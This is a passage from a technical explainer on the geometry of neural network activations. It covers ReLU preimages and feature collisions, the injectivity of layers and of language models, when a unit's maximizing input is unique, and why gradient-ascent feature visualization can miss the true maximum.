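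Each positive output gives an equation for the input, while each zero output gives only an inequality. If the weight vectors of the units with positive outputs span the input space, the equations have one solution, so the preimage is a single point. Otherwise, the input can move in some directions without changing any positive output.

The units that are off then determine how far the input can move. The preimage is bounded if moving in any free direction eventually switches one of them on, and unbounded otherwise. The test projects the weight vectors of the off units onto the free directions and uses linear programming to check whether the projected vectors surround the origin. The off units could also restrict the input to a single point, but only if more of their boundaries met at that point than there are free dimensions, which Behrmann and colleagues consider very unlikely.

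The hidden layer in the box example outputs (1, 0) when x₁ = 1 and x₂ ≤ 0. The positive output fixes x₁, but x₂ can decrease indefinitely without switching the second unit on, so the preimage is a ray. Adding a third unit that computes max(0, −x₂ − 2) would end the ray at x₂ = −2 and make the preimage a line segment.

Behrmann and colleagues applied the test to a classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its first layer had 3,500 ReLU units, a width they chose so that about 784 would often be on, because determining an image's 784 pixels takes 784 independent equations. Test images that switched on at least 784 units had single-point preimages, assuming the equations were independent. When between 723 and 784 units were on, some preimages were bounded and others unbounded. Below 723, all were unbounded. The bounded preimages larger than a point allowed only changes too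 small to see.

In a smaller network with 100 first-layer units, an image of a 3 was altered until it looked like a 6, and in another case like a 4, without changing any of the 100 outputs. ReLU is only part of the reason, because a tanh layer of the same width would also give identical outputs for many different images. Keeping 100 outputs fixed puts at most 100 linear constraints on a 784-pixel image, which leaves at least 684 independent directions in which the image can change, even if every ReLU unit is on.

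### Colliding images

Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) searched for such images systematically in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*. They say two inputs collide if a layer gives the same outputs for both. Their main proposition applies when a target input switches on N₊ units of a ReLU layer with d inputs, where N₊ is less than d. The inputs that collide with the target then form a convex polytope, possibly unbounded, inside a flat subspace of at least d − N₊ dimensions. The proof uses the same equations and inequalities as the preimage test.

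The d inputs are pixels only in the first layer. In a deeper layer, they are the previous layer's outputs, so some points of the polytope may not correspond to any image. Li and colleagues therefore searched over images directly. They kept the target's active units close to their original values and made one of the other units as negative as possible, which leads towards a corner of the polytope. Choosing a different unit gives a different corner. Any weighted average of the corners should also collide with the target, at least approximately.

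Their MNIST network had two hidden layers of 256 units. With an image of a 7 as the target, they found five corners starting from the target and five starting from a different image. The corners in the second group clearly did not look like 7s. They drew 2,000 random mixtures from each group, and the network classified all of them as 7 with a confidence of 1.0. The average distance between corners was 1.33 in the first group and 1.28 in the second, compared with 10.21 between images in the dataset.

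Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on photographs. The network again assigned all 2,000 mixtures from each polytope to the target's class, with average confidences from 0.963 to 0.996. The corners were 12% to 24% as far apart as typical photographs, but the differences among them were hard to see. To make the differences more visible, they also built images from patches of real photographs. Starting from an image of a church, they found a polytope that collided with an image of a meat cleaver. The network classified every mixture as a cleaver, but its average confidence was 0.800, compared with 0.999 for the target.

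The patch images collided only approximately, since an exact collision would have left the confidence unchanged. Images that share a class are also weaker evidence of a collision than images that match on every unit's value. Width contributes too, as it did with the 100-unit layer, because 256 units leave at least 528 free directions in a 784-pixel image whatever the activation function. Li and colleagues add that sigmoid and tanh can produce approximate collisions where they saturate.

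### Why collisions need not produce ties at the maximum

Both studies started from ordinary images rather than maximizing inputs. If a maximizing input collides with another allowed input, both maximize the unit. A typical photograph has many pixel values strictly between their limits, so it can move along a free direction and stay within the allowed set. A maximizing input is usually at the edge of that set, so the same move may take it outside.

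Suppose a maximizing input x* lies inside one of the network's linear regions, where the unit's pre-activation is g·x + c. The vector g is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the first-layer units that are on. Moving in a free direction d doesn't change the outputs of those units, so g·d = 0.

On a ball of radius ρ, if g is not zero, x* must be ρg/‖g‖, for the same reason as with a single unit. Every free direction is then perpendicular to x*, and

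‖x* + d‖² = ρ² + ‖d‖²

This is more than ρ², so any step in a free direction leaves the ball. On a box, if no entry of g is zero, every pixel of x* is at the end of its range that gives the higher value. Any change that stays inside the box lowers the unit's value. A change in a free direction must therefore leave the box, because it would not lower the value. A layer can therefore have 528 free directions at x* without creating a tie.

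Ties remain possible if g is zero, if the allowed set is a box and g has a zero entry, or if x* lies on a border between regions. The plateaus are an example of the first case, and the edge of the box is an example of the second. Subtracting 1.01 times the second term in the plateau example gives a tie on a border. The unit's value then rises until x₁ = 0.5 and falls after it, so all points on the chord at x₁ = 0.5 tie for the maximum.

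A penalty on the squared norm also prevents two images with the same first-layer outputs from tying for the maximum. Their midpoint has the same outputs, because the set of images that produce those outputs is convex. If the two images tied on activation minus penalty, they would have equal norms and the midpoint would have a smaller norm, so the midpoint would score higher than both.

### Layers that lose no information

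A layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020), by Puthawala and colleagues, shows that a ReLU layer is injective on the whole input space exactly when, in every region, the weight vectors of the units that are on span that space. With zero biases, a unit that is on for an input x is off for −x. Since x and −x each need n different units on, a layer with n input coordinates needs at least 2n units. A layer that computes max(0, xᵢ) and max(0, −xᵢ) for every coordinate xᵢ achieves this minimum, because subtracting the second output from the first recovers xᵢ.

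A layer with random weights needs far more units to be injective. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, studies independent Gaussian weights with zero biases as the numbers of units and inputs grow in a fixed ratio. The probability that the layer is injective tends to 0 if the ratio of units to inputs is below a critical value, and to 1 if it is above. Xie proves that this critical ratio is at least 4 and below 7, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698. For 784 pixels, that would be about 5,250 units. A typical input switches on half the units, so a ratio a little above 2 would be enough for most inputs. The critical ratio is higher because it depends on the input direction that switches on the fewest units.

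Restricting the inputs to a bounded set can make it easier for a layer to be injective. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2023) gives an example with three units whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. With zero biases, an input along one of these vectors switches on only that unit, and the layer loses information. With biases of 0.5, at least two units are on everywhere in the unit disc, and the layer is injective there.

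Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Leaky ReLU makes the question much simpler. A leaky ReLU layer is injective exactly when its weight vectors span the input space, which n units can do (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024, *Injectivity of ReLU layers*). But it does shrink some differences. With a slope of 0.01, pre-activations of −0.2 and −5 become −0.002 and −0.05. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a slope of zero removes a coordinate, while a slope between 0 and 1 contracts it. Inputs that tie exactly under ReLU can therefore nearly tie under leaky ReLU.

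Whether a layer is injective doesn't determine whether a later unit has a unique maximizing input. The layer that computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x) is injective, but a unit that adds the layer's outputs computes |x|, which has two maximizing inputs on the interval from −1 to 1. Conversely, the layer that computes max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂) is not injective on the unit disc, but a unit that subtracts the second output from the first has exactly one maximizing input there.

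## Do sigmoid and tanh guarantee a unique maximizing input in a deep network?

Sigmoid and tanh do not guarantee a unique maximizing input in a deep network. A unit can have two maximizing inputs or a line of them, and for some units every input is a maximizing input. The table gives an example of each, where f is the activation function of the hidden units. The last column shows the result for ReLU with the same weights.

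| Unit | Allowed set | Sigmoid | Tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x₁) − f(x₁ − 0.5) | disc of radius 1 | all points with x₁ = 0.25 | all points with x₁ = 0.25 | all points with x₁ ≥ 0.5 |
| f(x₁ − 4) + f(x₂ − 4) | disc of radius 4 | two points, near (3.98, 0.42) and (0.42, 3.98) | two points, near (4, 0) and (0, 4) | every allowed input |
| f(x) + f(−x) | interval from −1 to 1 | every allowed input | every allowed input | −1 and 1 |

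As with a single unit, applying another sigmoid or tanh to these units would not change their maximizing inputs. In the last row, sigmoid and tanh have more maximizing inputs than ReLU.

### A weight matrix that discards a direction

The slope of σ(x₁) − σ(x₁ − 0.5) in the direction of x₁ is σ′(x₁) − σ′(x₁ − 0.5). The sigmoid's slope σ′ is the same at z and −z and shrinks as z moves away from zero. The two slopes therefore cancel only where x₁ and x₁ − 0.5 are equally far from zero, at x₁ = 0.25. The unit's output rises up to that point and falls after it, so its maximum is σ(0.25) − σ(−0.25), about 0.124. Since x₂ has no effect, every point on the chord x₁ = 0.25, which has length 1.94, is a maximizing input.

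The cause is the hidden layer's weight matrix. Both of its rows are (1, 0), so both hidden units depend only on x₁. Inverting the sigmoid on either output recovers x₁ but not x₂.

As with ReLU, a unit can ignore a direction and still have a unique maximizing input. The unit σ(x₁) also ignores x₂, but (1, 0) is its only maximizing input on the disc. The first example has a tie because its peak lies inside the disc, where x₂ can change without leaving the disc.

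A unit also has infinitely many maximizing inputs in any network whose first layer has fewer units than the image has pixels, if one maximizing input lies strictly inside the ball. Moving that input slightly in a direction that changes no first-layer pre-activation keeps it in the ball and leaves the unit's activation the same. This is true whatever activation functions the network uses.

### The convex part of the sigmoid

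In the second example, σ(x₁ − 4) + σ(x₂ − 4), the hidden layer's weight matrix is the identity, so the layer is invertible. The unit still has two maximizing inputs.

The unit increases with both x₁ and x₂, so its maximum lies on the edge of the disc, on the arc from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Along this arc, the unit's value rises from 0.518 at (4, 0) to about 0.522 near (3.98, 0.42), then falls to 0.473 at the midpoint, (2.83, 2.83). Swapping x₁ and x₂ doesn't change the value, so there is an equally high peak near (0.42, 3.98).

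The sigmoid is convex for negative z, so its slope increases as z rises towards zero. On this disc, neither hidden pre-activation exceeds zero. At the midpoint, both are −1.17 and each hidden unit outputs 0.237. At the first peak, they are −0.02 and −3.58, and the outputs are 0.495 and 0.027. The midpoint has the higher total pre-activation, but the first peak has the higher total output, because in the convex part raising one pre-activation a lot adds more than raising both a little.

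Changing both biases from −4 to 4 removes the tie. The pre-activations then range from 0 to 8, where the sigmoid is strictly concave, and the only maximizing input is (2.83, 2.83). Two inputs cannot tie for the maximum of a strictly concave function, because their midpoint would have a higher value.

Udell and Boyd (2014) prove in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* that the general form of this problem, maximizing a sum of sigmoidal functions over a convex set, is NP-hard. They call a function sigmoidal if it is convex up to some point and concave after it, and either part may be missing. Their proof uses the function x(x − 1) on the interval from 0 to 1, which is convex throughout and reaches its maximum, zero, only at the two ends. Maximizing the sum then amounts to deciding whether a system of linear equations has a solution made of zeros and ones.

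Any unit that takes its input from a single hidden layer of sigmoids fits Udell and Boyd's framework, even if some of its weights are negative, because −σ(z) equals σ(−z) − 1. They also cite a 1989 theorem by Cybenko, which implies that weighted sums of sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set arbitrarily closely. That includes functions with any number of equally high peaks, so using sigmoids barely restricts how a later unit's output can vary with the input.

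### Cancellation

In the third example, the two hidden outputs always add up to 1, because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). Either output alone determines x, but the sum contains no information about it. With tanh, the sum is always 0.

Changing the second output's weight from 1 to 0.99 breaks this tie. The unit then computes 0.99 + 0.01σ(x), and its only maximizing input on the interval is x = 1. However, its value varies only from 0.9927 to 0.9973, so every allowed input gives a value within 0.5% of the maximum.

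### Why sigmoid and tanh networks have no plateaus

A unit in a deep sigmoid or tanh network still can't have a plateau unless it is constant everywhere, whereas a unit in a ReLU network can.

The proof uses the fact that these units are real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal a convergent power series. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves this for the sigmoid. The exponential e⁻ᶻ is real-analytic and 1 + e⁻ᶻ is never zero, so its reciprocal, the sigmoid σ(z), is real-analytic. Tanh is real-analytic too, because it equals 2σ(2z) − 1. Sums and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, so a network built from them is as well.

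*The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof that the zeros of a real-analytic function have zero volume unless the function is zero everywhere. Where the function is zero but its gradient isn't, the zeros locally form a surface, which has no volume. At any other zero, some higher derivative is nonzero, because otherwise the power series there would be zero, and so would the whole function. The same reasoning then applies to one of the partial derivatives.

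Let F(x) be the unit's value and M its highest value on the allowed set. Every maximizing input is a zero of F(x) − M, which is real-analytic, so the set of maximizing inputs has zero volume unless F equals M everywhere. The same argument rules out a plateau at any other height. On the surface of a ball in two or more dimensions, the argument applies to area instead of volume.

Zero volume is a weak restriction in a space with many dimensions. For the first-layer neuron with a 3 × 3 filter, the maximizing inputs in a box can form a 3,045-dimensional set and still have zero volume.

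This result divides activation functions differently from the claim by Paria and colleagues. GELU and SiLU rule out plateaus because they are real-analytic, even though they are not strictly increasing. Leaky ReLU is strictly increasing but allows plateaus. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up the activation functions of 18 language models, including GPT-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all were real-analytic.

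*Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs* (2024) shows that when a network's weight matrices have full rank and its structure meets further conditions, almost every choice of weights gives a Morse function. This is a smooth function whose critical points, where its gradient is zero, are all non-degenerate. Such points are isolated, which rules out a line of maximizing inputs through the inside of the ball like the one in the first example. The result doesn't cover maximizing inputs on the boundary, such as the two in the second example.

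### Why exact ties are fragile

Adding a small random linear term to the unit's value breaks any exact tie. This holds for any continuous unit, with any activation functions and at any depth, as long as the allowed set K is closed and bounded.

Let a be a vector with one small number per pixel, and let

S(a) = max over x in K of [F(x) + a·x]

For a fixed x, the expression in brackets is a constant plus a linear function of a. The maximum of such functions is convex, so S is convex.

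Suppose x* is a maximizing input for a particular a. For any other vector b, the maximum is at least the value at x*, so

S(b) ≥ F(x*) + b·x* = S(a) + (b − a)·x*

As a function of b, the right-hand side is a plane with slope x* that touches the graph of S at a and never rises above it. If S is differentiable at a, only one such plane exists, and its slope is the gradient of S at a. Every maximizing input must then equal that gradient, so there is only one.

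A convex function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. So if we draw a at random from any distribution with a density, the tilted unit has a unique maximizing input with probability one. The entries of a can be as small as we like. On a ball of radius ρ, if a has norm at most δ, the original unit's value at the new maximizing input is within 2δρ of its maximum.

The third example illustrates the proof. The unit is 1 everywhere on the interval from −1 to 1, so S(a) = 1 + |a|. For positive a, the slope and the maximizing input are both 1, and for negative a, both are −1. At a = 0 the graph has a kink. The lines that touch the graph there without crossing it have every slope from −1 to 1, and these slopes are the inputs that tie for the maximum.

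*On the location of the maximum of a process* (López and Pimentel, 2016) applies the same idea to functions that are themselves random, extending an argument from *On the location of the maximum of a continuous stochastic process* (2012). López and Pimentel prove that if a continuous random function on a closed and bounded set has a finite expected maximum, its maximizer is unique with probability one exactly when the expected maximum, as a function of the tilt, is differentiable at zero. The derivative at zero is then the maximizer's average location.

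Random weights do not necessarily have the same effect as a random linear term. For example, the ReLU unit 1 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) keeps its plateau after a small change to its weights. But adding 0.01(x₁ + x₂) leaves (0, 0) as the only maximizing input, because the linear term changes the unit's value by different amounts at different inputs. *Almost Sure Uniqueness of a Global Minimum Without Convexity* (2018) proves uniqueness for random functions in statistics, but it also assumes a condition that excludes degenerate cases.

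### Ties that remain when the final weights are random

The convexity argument also applies to the unit's own weights, v. Let h(x) be the vector of outputs of the layer below, so that the unit's pre-activation is v·h(x) + c. The maximum of this over x is a convex function of v, so for almost every v, two inputs can both attain the maximum only if the earlier layers map them to the same h(x).

A sigmoid or tanh layer maps different inputs to different outputs if its weight matrix is one-to-one. If every layer below a unit does this, the unit has exactly one maximizing input for almost every choice of its own weights. Invertible activation functions therefore help in a deep network, but the weight matrices must also be one-to-one, and exceptional weights in the unit itself can still produce ties. The same result holds for leaky ReLU, and for ReLU layers that are one-to-one.

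The three examples differ in this respect:

- If the first term of the second example has a weight of 1.01, only the peak near (3.98, 0.42) is still a maximum.
- The third example's tie also breaks, as the weight of 0.99 showed.
- Giving the second term of the first example a weight of 1.01 only moves the chord to x₁ ≈ 0.21, because the hidden layer still discards x₂. Breaking that tie takes a change to the hidden layer itself. If its second unit computes σ(x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.5), the only maximizing input is near (0.22, −0.97).

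A result that holds for "almost every" choice of weights may not hold for the weights that an architecture imposes. For example, a channel average in a convolutional network gives every position the same weight. The second example has this form, with two positions of one pixel each, and its tie is between the same pattern in either position. The architecture of a channel average produces such ties, apart from effects at the image's edges.

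### Rounding brings plateaus back

The no-plateau result assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding can create ties in deep networks, as it does in a single sigmoid unit. In the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a sigmoid output closer to 1 than to that number rounds to exactly 1. The table gives the pre-activation above which this happens with correct rounding.

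| Number format | Sigmoid rounds to 1 above | Tanh rounds to 1 above |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 37.4 | 19.1 |
| 32-bit | 17.3 | 9.0 |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format | 6.2 | 3.5 |

In actual programs, the functions can become flat earlier. If a program evaluates 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 1 above about 16.6 because the denominator rounds to 1. Eigen's *Fix accuracy of logistic sigmoid*, a change to a C++ library for linear algebra, replaces any argument above 16 with 16, which makes the output constant. The code it replaced did the same at about 15.7. For tanh, Eigen limits the argument to between −9 and 9, while rten_vecmath, a Rust library, returns exactly 1 starting at 9.02.

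Rounding causes no such problem at the sigmoid's lower end, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid's output stays above zero until z is about −104. Rounding therefore flattens the sigmoid at high outputs, where activation maximization searches, whereas ReLU is flat where its output is zero.

Comparing pre-activations avoids these ties in a first-layer unit but not always in a deeper one, because rounding in the layers below can make the pre-activation itself constant over a region. Suppose a second-layer unit's pre-activation is σ(40x₁) on the disc of radius 1. In exact arithmetic, its only maximizing input is (1, 0). In 32-bit arithmetic with the formula above, every point with x₁ above about 0.416 gives exactly 1, and these points cover 24% of the disc.

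Li and colleagues describe approximate collisions for saturating functions, and rounding can also make these collisions exact. For example, the sigmoid outputs for pre-activations of 20 and 50 differ by about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to 1.

Even before that point, inverting the function becomes unreliable. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* argues that injective activation functions such as ELU and leaky ReLU only replace exact invariance with an unstable inverse. The sigmoid's inverse is also unstable. Around z = 15, two neighbouring 32-bit outputs correspond to pre-activations about 0.2 apart.

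### Pooling and normalization

Some common layers produce ties whatever the activation function is. Max pooling, for example, outputs the largest of several values. On the disc of radius 1, max(σ(x₁), σ(x₂)) has two maximizing inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the sigmoid with any other strictly increasing function gives the same two inputs, because such a function doesn't change which value is largest.

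Max pooling can also create a plateau in a sigmoid network. The maximum of two numbers p and q equals p + max(0, q − p), so pooling contains a ReLU and is not real-analytic. A unit that computes σ(x₁) − max(σ(x₁), σ(x₂)) reaches its maximum of zero wherever x₁ ≥ x₂, which is half the disc.

Layer normalization, which most language models use in some form, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The vectors (1, 0, −1), (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (2, 1, 0) all become (1.22, 0, −1.22), so every later unit has the same activation for all three. If an input that produces one of these vectors maximizes a later unit, any allowed input that produces another of them also maximizes it.

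In practice, programs add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so inputs that differ only in scale nearly tie instead of tying exactly. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, the normalized versions of (1, 0, −1) and (0.5, 0, −0.5) differ by about 0.00003 in their first entry. Adding the same number to every entry still has no effect, so (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) have identical normalized versions.

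### What the injectivity of language models implies for one unit

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, lose no information despite all these ways to lose it. For almost all parameter values, any two different prompts up to a fixed length give different vectors at the last token, the position from which the model predicts the next token.

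The proof applies the theorem about zeros to the parameters instead of the input. For a given pair of prompts, the squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the parameters. It isn't zero everywhere, because some parameters give the two prompts different vectors. The set of parameters that give them the same vector therefore has zero volume. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of parameters that do this for at least one pair also has zero volume. Random initialization avoids this set with probability one, and the paper shows that gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 does not move the parameters into it.

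Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found none. They reconstructed 100 20-token prompts without error from GPT-2 Small's vectors at all positions in one layer.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to each layer separately and stresses that it depends on the set of prompts being finite. ReLU lies slightly outside the formal result because it is not real-analytic. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions in full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits, but rounding them to 4 bits caused a small number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding the weights to 4 bits. Rounding weights gives a different network whose outputs can still vary finely, while rounding activations merges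 outputs that are close together.

The theorem is about a whole vector, but it also tells us about a single unit that computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, such as the score for a possible next word. For any two prompts, the weights that give both the same value form a hyperplane, which has zero volume. Finitely many hyperplanes together also have zero volume, so for almost every choice of weights, the unit has a different value for every prompt and exactly one prompt maximizes it.

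This uniqueness depends on exact arithmetic much more than the injectivity of the whole vector does. Mistral-7B, one of the tested models, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion three-token prompts. A 32-bit number can take only about 4.3 billion values, so on average at least 7,600 of these prompts share each value a unit can output. These ties need not occur at the maximum, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum gap between the unit's outputs for the best and second-best prompts.

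The theorem also does not cover searches over images. Pixel values in activation maximization vary continuously, so there are infinitely many allowed inputs, and the argument from finitely many pairs no longer works. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem and acknowledge that components such as layer normalization are not injective on continuous inputs.

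## What does gradient ascent find when it searches for a maximizing input?

Gradient ascent stops when small steps no longer increase the unit's activation or when it reaches its step limit. In either case, the input it finds may not be a maximizing input. For small ReLU networks, an exact method can compute the true maximum and show how far below it a run ended.

### The algorithm

The network's weights stay fixed, and only the image changes. Starting from random noise, the algorithm repeats four steps:

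1. Run the image x through the network and record the unit's activation a(x).
2. Work backwards through the layers with the chain rule to get the gradient ∇a(x), which gives the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel.
3. Replace x with x + η∇a(x), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.
4. Return the image to the allowed set. On a sphere of radius ρ, this means multiplying the image by ρ/‖x‖. On a box, it means cutting off pixel values at their limits.

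The gradient contains no information about distant images. On a sphere, a run stops when the gradient points straight outwards, because step 4 then undoes step 3. On a box, it stops when every pixel with a nonzero slope has reached the limit that the slope pushes it towards. Lower local maxima meet these conditions as well as the highest maximum.

In a sigmoid example from the previous section, the unit 1.01σ(x₁ − 4) + σ(x₂ − 4) has one maximizing input on the disc of radius 4, near (3.98, 0.42), with a value of 0.527. It also has a local maximum near (0.42, 3.98), with a value of 0.522. Because both hidden units stay in the convex part of the sigmoid, the larger coordinate grows faster during gradient ascent. Runs that start with x₁ clearly above x₂ therefore reach the maximizing input, while runs that start with x₂ clearly above x₁ end at the local maximum. With random starting points,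 about half the runs end at each, even though the two values differ.

A further difficulty in ReLU networks is that the gradient describes only the linear region that contains the current image, as Yu and Gao (2024) point out in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*. Even a small step can cross into a region with a very different slope. The gradient also stays constant within each region, so it doesn't shrink as a run approaches a maximum on a border between regions. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, conclude that the size of the gradient is not a reliable sign that a run has reached a maximum.

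The unit max(0, x₁) − 1.01 max(0, x₁ − 0.5) peaks at x₁ = 0.5, with a slope of 1 just below the peak and −0.01 above it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run at x₁ = 0.499 jumps to 0.599, drifts back in 100 steps of 0.001, and then jumps again. The activation stays between 0.499 and 0.5 throughout. A rule that stops the run when the activation stops rising could therefore stop it at any point in this cycle, so two runs could return visibly different values of x₁.

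### Nine starts per unit in sigmoid networks

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues tested how much the starting image matters. Without using labels, they trained three-layer deep belief networks and three-layer stacks of autoencoders that learn to restore corrupted inputs. The training data were 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 × 12 pixels. For each second- or third-layer unit they studied, they ran gradient ascent from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation.

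Most of the nine runs produced roughly the same pattern and similar final activations. This surprised Erhan and colleagues, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the image. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the activation of units in these networks tends to have a single peak.

Their own formula for the gradient suggests a partial explanation. Suppose a second-layer unit gives weight vⱼ to hidden unit j, which has weight vector wⱼ and pre-activation zⱼ. The gradient of the second-layer unit's pre-activation is then

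v₁σ′(z₁)w₁ + v₂σ′(z₂)w₂ + … + vₘσ′(zₘ)wₘ

If every zⱼ is close to zero, every slope σ′(zⱼ) is close to 0.25, and the gradient is nearly the same for every image. The second-layer unit then behaves almost like a weighted sum of pixels, which has exactly one maximizing input on a sphere. This can't be the whole explanation, because activation maximization tended to give sharper patterns than the weighted sum of first-layer filters, which Erhan and colleagues also drew.

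Nine runs are also weak evidence about a single unit. If other peaks attracted 28% of all starting images, nine runs would still miss those peaks about one time in twenty. The runs also explored only a limited part of the sphere, because their starting images were fairly similar. Each pixel was a random number between 0 and 1, so two starting images were typically about 41° apart, whereas two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles.

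When Erhan and colleagues moved to patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single optimum. They suspected that digits and small patches are easy to model, and that larger images are too complex for one pattern to represent a higher-layer unit. The difference was in the data, so the earlier convergence is hard to attribute to the sigmoid.

### White images that gradient ascent misses

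Since 2009, networks have become deeper, their input images have become larger, and most now use ReLU or a variant of it. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, suspected that these changes make the search much less reliable. They tested this on simple functions whose best input they already knew. The inputs are images whose pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and an entirely white image gives the highest value.

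The table shows three of their functions, each of which applies one expression to every pixel and adds up the results. LReLU is leaky ReLU, here with a slope of 0.1 below zero.

| Expression for each pixel | Slope if x > 0 | Slope if x < 0 | A pixel that starts at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 0 | never moves |
| LReLU(x) | 1 | 0.1 | turns white, but slowly |
| LReLU(x) + LReLU(−0.2x) | 0.98 | −0.1 | turns black |

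The white image is the only maximizing input of all three functions, including the one with ReLU. The failures come entirely from the search.

In the first function, a negative pixel has no gradient, so about half of a random image never changes. In the second, all pixels move in the right direction but at different speeds, which Linse and colleagues call a "race of patterns". With a learning rate of 0.01, a pixel at 0.5 turns white after 50 steps, while a pixel at −0.5 takes 500 steps to reach zero. With two such leaky ReLUs in a row, the negative pixel would take 5,000 steps. A researcher who stops early sees the fast pixels and may mistake them for the whole pattern that maximizes the unit.

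The third function has a local maximum at black. A white pixel contributes 0.98 and a black one 0.1, but to become white, a negative pixel has to pass through zero, where it contributes nothing. For an image of 784 pixels, each of the 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations of black and white pixels is therefore a local maximum. If each starting pixel is equally likely to be positive or negative, a run ends with about half the pixels white and an activation of about 423, compared with a maximum of 768. Nearly all runs end between 385 and 460, so similar final activations, such as those in the 2009 experiment, are not evidence that the runs came close to the maximum.

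Linse and colleagues propose ProxyGrad, which changes the gradient but not the network. Step 1 of the algorithm uses the original ReLUs, so the recorded activation is correct. Step 2 treats each ReLU as a leaky ReLU with a larger slope below zero. In the third test function, using a slope of 0.3 in step 2 changes the −0.1 in the table to +0.1. A negative pixel then moves towards white, even though this lowers the activation until the pixel reaches zero.

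They tried this on the class scores of ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. Every step had the same length, so neither method gained an advantage from larger gradients. Some runs also blurred and slightly rotated the image after each step, a common way to favour robust patterns. The table gives the approximate average class score.

| Steps | Blur and rotation | Ordinary gradient | ProxyGrad |
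|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | no | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | yes | 100 | 130 |

ProxyGrad found higher scores, so the ordinary runs had generally not reached the maximum after 500 steps. The ProxyGrad runs may not have reached it either, and neither result shows whether several images reach the same maximum.

Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU in both the forward and backward passes did not help, because the resulting images tended to activate the original network less than ordinary ones did, whatever the slope. ProxyGrad also got worse when the slope was too large. At a slope of 0.3, it produced something like animal faces even for the class "poncho". Linse and colleagues speculate that a part of the network that processes faces dominated the search. A feature visualization can therefore contain patterns that come from the search method.

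### When the gradient is zero from the start

If the chosen unit itself ends in a ReLU and is off for the starting image, the whole gradient is zero and the search stays at that image. For example, the earlier unit with weights (3, 4) and bias −4.9 has a unique maximizing input in the disc of radius 1, but it is off on nearly all of the disc, so a search from a random point in the disc almost always stays where it started.

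This failure can look like a tie between maximizing inputs. Ten runs would typically return ten different inputs, all with an activation of exactly 0, just as they would for an inactive unit. Fischetti and Jo encountered this problem in a small digit classifier, where their preliminary gradient-based search often failed to find any image with an activation above zero.

The risk is greater for features from a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to keep most features at zero on any given input. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, trained such autoencoders on a network that classifies microscope images of neurons from Parkinson's patients and healthy people. In one version with 3,866 working features, an average of 2.9 were active at each image position, so on average each feature was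 active at about one position in 1,300. Random noise is unlike the training images, so the rate for noise could be lower or higher.

Park and colleagues used gated sparse autoencoders, in which each feature also has an on/off gate. The gate's output is flat on both sides of its threshold, so it passes no gradient either. Searches on such features can still succeed, and Park and colleagues obtained images that matched recognizable structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also shows feature visualizations for an image classifier's sparse-autoencoder features, next to photographs that activate each feature to different degrees.

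The simplest remedy is to maximize the pre-activation, which has a gradient even when the ReLU is off. In the example above, this leads to (0.6, 0.8) from practically any start. If the highest pre-activation a run finds is still negative, the run never switched the unit on. This remedy removes only the last ReLU, so the ReLUs in earlier layers can still block parts of the gradient.

Lucid, the feature visualization library that Olah and colleagues released, changes the gradient instead. It lets gradients pass through ReLUs that are off so that a search can start, then returns to the true gradient, whereas ProxyGrad uses its modified gradient throughout. A researcher can also start from a photograph that already activates the feature, but the result may resemble that photograph.

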